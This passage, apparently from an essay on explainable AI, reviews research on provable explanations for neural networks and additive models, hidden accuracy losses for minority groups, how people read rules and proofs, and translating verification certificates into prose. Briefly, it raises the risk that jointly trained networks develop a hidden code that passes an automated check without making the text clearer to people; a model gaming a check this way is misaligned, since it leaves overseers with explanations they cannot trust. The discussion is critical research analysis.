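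These explanations are fast to produce because nobody proves them. The last column shows how many passed a test, and on ImageNet almost one in five failed. A selection that passes may still fail against a stronger attack. Unlike sufficient reasons, the network's explanations are not guaranteed by definition to be faithful, so premise 1 needs separate evidence.

The short selections are also less informative than they look. For handwritten digits, 1.4% of the image is about 11 pixels, but the other pixels can change only slightly, so a robust network needs hardly any pixels fixed. In another version, the program replaced the unselected pixels with random values, and the network selected only about five pixels, too few for a person to recognise a digit. The network may have learned to choose different pixels for different digits, so that its choice encodes the answer. The prediction would then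 depend on the selected pixels, as the test requires, but a person couldn't learn from them what makes the image a 3 or an 8.

In OpenAI's 2024 prover-verifier experiments, training a language model to write solutions that a weaker model could check also made it somewhat less accurate. A solution that is easy to check may still not show how the model reached its answer.

### Additive networks with provable explanations

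Another approach is to choose a type of network for which proofs are easier. A neural additive model has the form

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is a small neural network that sees only one feature. If the total is at least zero, the model approves. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this structure to find a sufficient reason with the fewest possible features, a problem that is usually out of reach for ordinary networks.

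Suppose an applicant has a score of 11, and a verifier calculates that varying each of four features could lower it by up to 2, 4, 4 and 10 respectively. The program first drops the features that could lower the score least. Dropping the first three could lower it by 10 in total, to 1, so the fourth has to stay and the explanation has one feature. The ordinary deletion algorithm might drop the fourth feature first. That could also lower the score to 1, but the algorithm then can't drop any others, so the explanation has three features.

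In practice, the verifier can rank the features without exact numbers. It narrows the possible range for each feature until the order is clear, and it can work on all the features at the same time. The program then uses binary search on the ranked list to find where to stop dropping features.

The tests compared this method with the deletion algorithm, which tried to drop the features in order of their estimated influence:

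| Data | Model's accuracy | New method | Deletion algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 30 features | 97.4% | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit, 20 features | 94.9% | 3.8 features, 133 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity credit, 23 features | 69.0% | 5.6 features, 318 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new method was slower on the home-equity data, but its explanations were much shorter. Both results are averages over 50 cases, excluding those with trivial explanations. The guarantees cover only limited changes to the features, and the limit was much tighter for the breast cancer data. When the researchers allowed the same changes for breast cancer as for the other datasets, the average explanation grew from 4.0 features to 9.8.

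The accuracy figures don't show how much accuracy the additive form loses, because that requires a comparison with an unrestricted model trained on the same data. The credit figure also needs explaining. The paper describes 1,000 cases with 20 features, which appears to be the German credit data, but the random forest that Calzavara and colleagues tested on that data was right only 73% of the time.

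The experiments also show that a readable model may still need a verifier. People usually read an additive model by plotting each feature's effect at many points. Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced points per query, which cut the time to between five and seven seconds. But only 31% of the resulting explanations were sufficient on the credit data, and 25% on the home-equity data. A feature's effect can dip sharply between two plotted points, so someone reading the plot can miss a change that reverses the decision.

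### How a small average loss can be a large one

A single accuracy figure treats all mistakes alike. Suppose a port screens 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are dangerous, and replaces an opaque model with a readable one:

| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous vehicles stopped | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Harmless vehicles stopped | 200 of 9,900 | 220 of 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 96.9% |

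Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but the readable model misses 90 dangerous vehicles instead of 10.

Angelino and colleagues used CORELS to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped and then frisked or searched. Officers found one in 3.3% of 325,800 cases, so a model that always predicted "no weapon" would have been right 96.7% of the time but found no weapons. The researchers therefore reported how many weapons each model would have found and how many people the police would have had to search. The rule lists CORELS produced found at least 40% of the weapons on average while selecting well under 25% of the people.

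The loss in accuracy can also fall on one group. Suppose 500 of a bank's 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and its opaque model is right about 90% of them and 90% of everyone else. A readable model that makes 100 more mistakes, all about the minority, is right about 89% of applicants overall but only 70% of the minority. An average over datasets can hide a large loss in the same way. Zhang and Sun's fair-by-construction networks lost far more accuracy on the COMPAS data than on average.

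A test may also be too small to detect such a loss. If a model classifies 90% of 1,000 test applicants correctly, its true accuracy could easily be two points higher or lower. If only 50 of those applicants belong to the minority, the measured accuracy for that group could be off by about eight points. Two models may therefore differ seriously in accuracy for a small group even when a study finds no significant difference between them.

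Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones would be. She also considers a stricter rule, which would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Under either rule, a bank would need to report not only each model's overall accuracy but also how often it wrongly refuses people who would repay and wrongly approves people who wouldn't, both for all applicants and for each group large enough to measure.

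## Whether people can read what the machine can check

A bank that gives up some accuracy for a short rule list assumes that people can follow the list. Premise 5 extends this assumption to every explanation that people have to rely on. Ana's rule seems to fit the assumption, since both she and a solver can use it. But even its proof took seven lines, and larger models need much longer rules and proofs.

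### How people cope with longer rules

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked people to do the checker's job. Participants saw a set of rules, some facts about an alien and a recommended meal, then decided whether the recommendation agreed with the rules. For example, under one rule coughing might mean windy weather, and under another a windy weekend might call for fruit and grains. The meals were for aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about food. In a second version, the rules recommended medicines. The researchers wrote all the rules themselves, and half of the recommendations were consistent with them.

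There were three experiments for each version, with 100 people recruited online for each. After excluding people who failed the practice questions, the researchers had between 70 and 88 left per experiment. They estimated how much longer people took as the rules became more complicated:

| Addition to the rules | Extra time, meals | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 3.8 s | 3.3 s |
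| One term in what a rule recommends | 1.3 s | 1.7 s |
| One new concept, such as "windy" | 8.4 s | 4.6 s |
| One repetition of a condition | 2.4 s | 2.1 s |

At these rates, ten lines take almost half a minute longer than two. After a correction for the number of tests, the effect of extra terms wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the effect of repetition in the medicine version.

Accuracy changed little. In the medicine version, it fell slightly with more lines and rose slightly with more new concepts. But participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and the least careful had already been excluded. People in a hurry might make more mistakes with long rules instead of taking longer.

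The researchers had expected people to work faster when a new concept had its own line, but people took 12 to 15 seconds longer than when the definition was part of a longer rule. A proof written for a checker contains many such lines, because it establishes many small results and uses them later. The lines that make a proof easy for a machine to check may therefore make it slow for people to read.

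These experiments don't show how well people understand sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason combines all its conditions in one rule, whereas the researchers varied the number of rules and the length of what each rule recommended. So we can't tell whether anyone could use a reason with about 20 features, the average for the small neural networks. The format may also matter, since Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2011 study of credit scoring by Huysmans and others in which people were more accurate with decision tables than with the other kinds of model tested.

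Explainability researchers rarely test their methods on readers. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and only 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the researchers agreed with the language model on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. The sample also excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Research on formal explanations usually measures readability by counting features or steps.

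### From a solver's proof to a few steps

Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, turn solver proofs into explanations for people. The proofs show that no solution can meet all of a user's requirements. They often include statements about several variables at once, or about variables that only the software uses, but each step of the explanations establishes facts about individual variables, using only the user's requirements and the results of earlier steps.

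The program removes any step that doesn't fit this pattern and gives its reasons to the later steps that relied on it. In Ana's seven-line proof, line 5 ("no missed payment, or a guarantor") is about two features, so the program would remove it. This leaves two steps:

1. The model approves people with a missed payment only if they have a guarantor. The supposed exception has a missed payment and was approved, so she has a guarantor.
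2. But she has no guarantor, so she can't exist.

The first step now combines two steps. The program can simplify such steps by removing unnecessary reasons. It can also search all the requirements and earlier results for better reasons, which takes longer.

Bleukx and colleagues tested the method on 100 unsolvable Sudokus, 100 scheduling problems with impossible deadlines, and 102 models to which they had added a mistake, such as a reversed comparison. On the Sudokus and schedules, the fastest variant was about 100 times faster than the best earlier method. Every variant was at least 10 times faster. On the models with mistakes, the earlier method ran out of time or memory in 29 cases. But the faster methods produced more complicated explanations:

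| Method | Sudokus: steps | Sudokus: requirements in hardest step | Models with mistakes: steps | Models with mistakes: requirements in hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest variant | 85.9 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Variant with the most thorough search for reasons | 62.6 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Earlier method | 37.2 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 1.4 |

Bleukx and colleagues describe their best explanations as similar in quality to those of the earlier method. That is true for the schedules, where both needed about two steps, but their Sudoku explanations were two-thirds longer than the earlier method's. The researchers didn't test any of the explanations on readers, and few people would want to follow 63 steps, even if each one is simple.

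### Turning a certificate into prose and back

Another way to help readers is to translate the certificate into ordinary prose, but then the translation needs checking too. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* uses two small neural networks. The first writes an English text, copying names directly from the certificate. The second tries to reconstruct the certificate from the text alone. A program then splits the original and the reconstruction into separate facts and compares them. The text passes if the reconstruction contains no wrong facts.

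Suppose Ana's bank wants to show that it never refuses anyone before a member of staff has reviewed the case. A program tries every path of up to six steps through the bank's procedure and finds no violation. The certificate contains six facts: the result, the six-step limit, and the four stages the program checked, which are receipt, credit check, scoring and review. Here are four possible texts:

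| Text | Reconstructed facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no violation within six steps. The search covered receipt, credit check, scoring and review." | Six right | Pass |
| The same, but with "fraud check" instead of "scoring" | Five right, one wrong | Fail |
| The same as the first, but without "within six steps" | Five right | Pass |
| The same as the first, but beginning "Applicants can be sure that a person reviews every refusal." | Six right | Pass |

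The third text leaves out the limit. An application that the bank sends back for missing documents might go through eight steps, which the search didn't cover. The fourth text includes the limit but begins with a promise that the search doesn't support. The comparison can't detect the unsupported promise because the certificate has no place to record one.

The paper measures omissions separately and argues that the right amount of detail depends on the type of certificate and the audience. This makes sense for a long list of stages, but omitting the limit makes the text's claim much stronger than the certificate supports.

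A more basic problem is that the paper's own sample texts only call whatever the program was checking "the property", so readers can learn that it holds without learning what it is. Also, "YES" means that the property holds in one type of certificate, but that it has been violated in another. Compliance staff may know how to interpret this, but Ana wouldn't.

The 90.0% pass rate is for 420 certificates about financial compliance procedures. For some types of certificate, the system tries 37 settings and keeps the text whose reconstruction recovers the most facts. The best single setting passed 61.7% of the time, and the best pair of general-purpose language models, which had one attempt per certificate, passed 76.1%. Some of the pair's failures wouldn't matter to a reader. In one, the model wrote "CounterPartyExposure" with a capital P, and the program rejected the text because the name didn't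 match exactly.

Networks trained together might also develop a hidden code that helps the second network reconstruct the certificate without making the text clearer to people. When the researchers shuffled the words in each text, the pass rate fell from 61.7% to 6.2%. They took this as evidence against a code, but shuffling would also destroy a code that depended on word order. A better test would be whether people can recover the facts from the text. The staff who run the procedures said they understood the texts, but the researchers leave a formal study with readers to future work.

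### Proofs that readers can try out

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) lets readers test a written proof on examples. One theorem in the paper is that x² − 1 is never prime if x is a whole number greater than 2. The usual proof factors it into (x − 1)(x + 1), where both factors are greater than 1. The proof works for x = 5, which gives 4 × 6 = 24, but it fails for x = 2 because the first factor is 1, and the product, 1 × 3 = 3, is prime.

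In their system, the reader chooses a value for x and sees each step worked out with that number. If the value breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, the system marks the steps that fail. Readers can also click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on. Language models write a version of the proof in Lean and link it to the original text, and Lean calculates the values.

Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of proofs in this system's explorable form and another pair as ordinary text, with the chatbot Gemini available for questions. They then described the proofs from memory. An instructor who didn't know which format they had used preferred the descriptions of explorable proofs in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of proofs and 90% for the other. On other questions about the proofs, the students averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the system and 1.67 with the chatbot.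 They were no better with the system at putting the steps of a proof in order. Thirteen of the sixteen preferred the system.

On average, the students tried 10.8 examples with explorable proofs but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions. They may have understood the proofs better because they could try examples quickly, rather than because Lean had checked the proofs. Kambhamettu and colleagues reply that the formal proof made the examples quick to try. The study was small and used short proofs, and it didn't test how much the students remembered later.

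The links between text and proof can also be wrong. The paper reports a count for only one proof, in which the system recovered 19 of 22 connections between steps. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that readers may wrongly trust such errors because the text is linked to a formal proof.

A bank could offer something similar for its decisions. Ana could replace "no guarantor" with "guarantor" and see that the second step of her explanation no longer works. But the study's participants were used to reading proofs, and most had taken advanced courses that required them, so we don't know how well this would work for the bank's customers.

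### Who has to read the explanation

Some would say that most people never need to read a proof. As with Necula's proof-carrying code, a bank's customers could read one sentence, "Changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision," and rely on a checker that independent experts have examined. This would also avoid the errors that can arise when someone translates a proof into prose.

Longer explanations can also do harm. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2015 study of medical software by Bussone and others, which found that overly detailed explanations increased people's trust but also made them rely on the software too much.

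The opposing view is that people who can't follow the reasons for a decision can't contest them, or notice that the specification is wrong. Suppose a clerk recorded Ana's missed payment by mistake. A certificate showing that the decision to refuse her follows the bank's policy won't help her discover this, because she has to know that the payment mattered before she can challenge the record. Similarly, the bonus policy met a strict standard of fairness although only women could lose money under it. An employee could object to that policy if she knew she had lost the bonus because of her parental leave, but being told that the policy passed a fairness check wouldn't give her that reason.

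Moshkovitz and colleagues partly support this view. They argue that faithfulness is rarely enough, and that researchers should specify what they are explaining and to whom. They also want user studies to measure whether explanations help people do a task, rather than whether people find them plausible. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% reported difficulty explaining results to end users. But Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output may not need a faithful explanation, which is closer to the first view.

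The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate the proof from what it proves. Most people can leave the proof to a checker, provided that someone competent has examined the checker. But they need to read the rule and the specification themselves, because these contain what they might want to dispute. Ana can read her two-condition rule without looking at the seven-line proof. Premise 5 therefore doesn't require one text that suits both people and machines, but it still fails when the rule itself is too long, as with the digit images whose sufficient reasons had 280 pixels.

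Specifications are often short, but people can still miss what is wrong with them. Trying examples may help here too. Many of the students who used explorable proofs began with numbers that broke the theorem's assumptions, to see what would go wrong. Someone reviewing a fairness specification could start with an awkward case, such as a woman on maternity leave, and check whom the solver compares her with. If it is a man on maternity leave, the reviewer knows, without reading any proof, that the specification needs more work.
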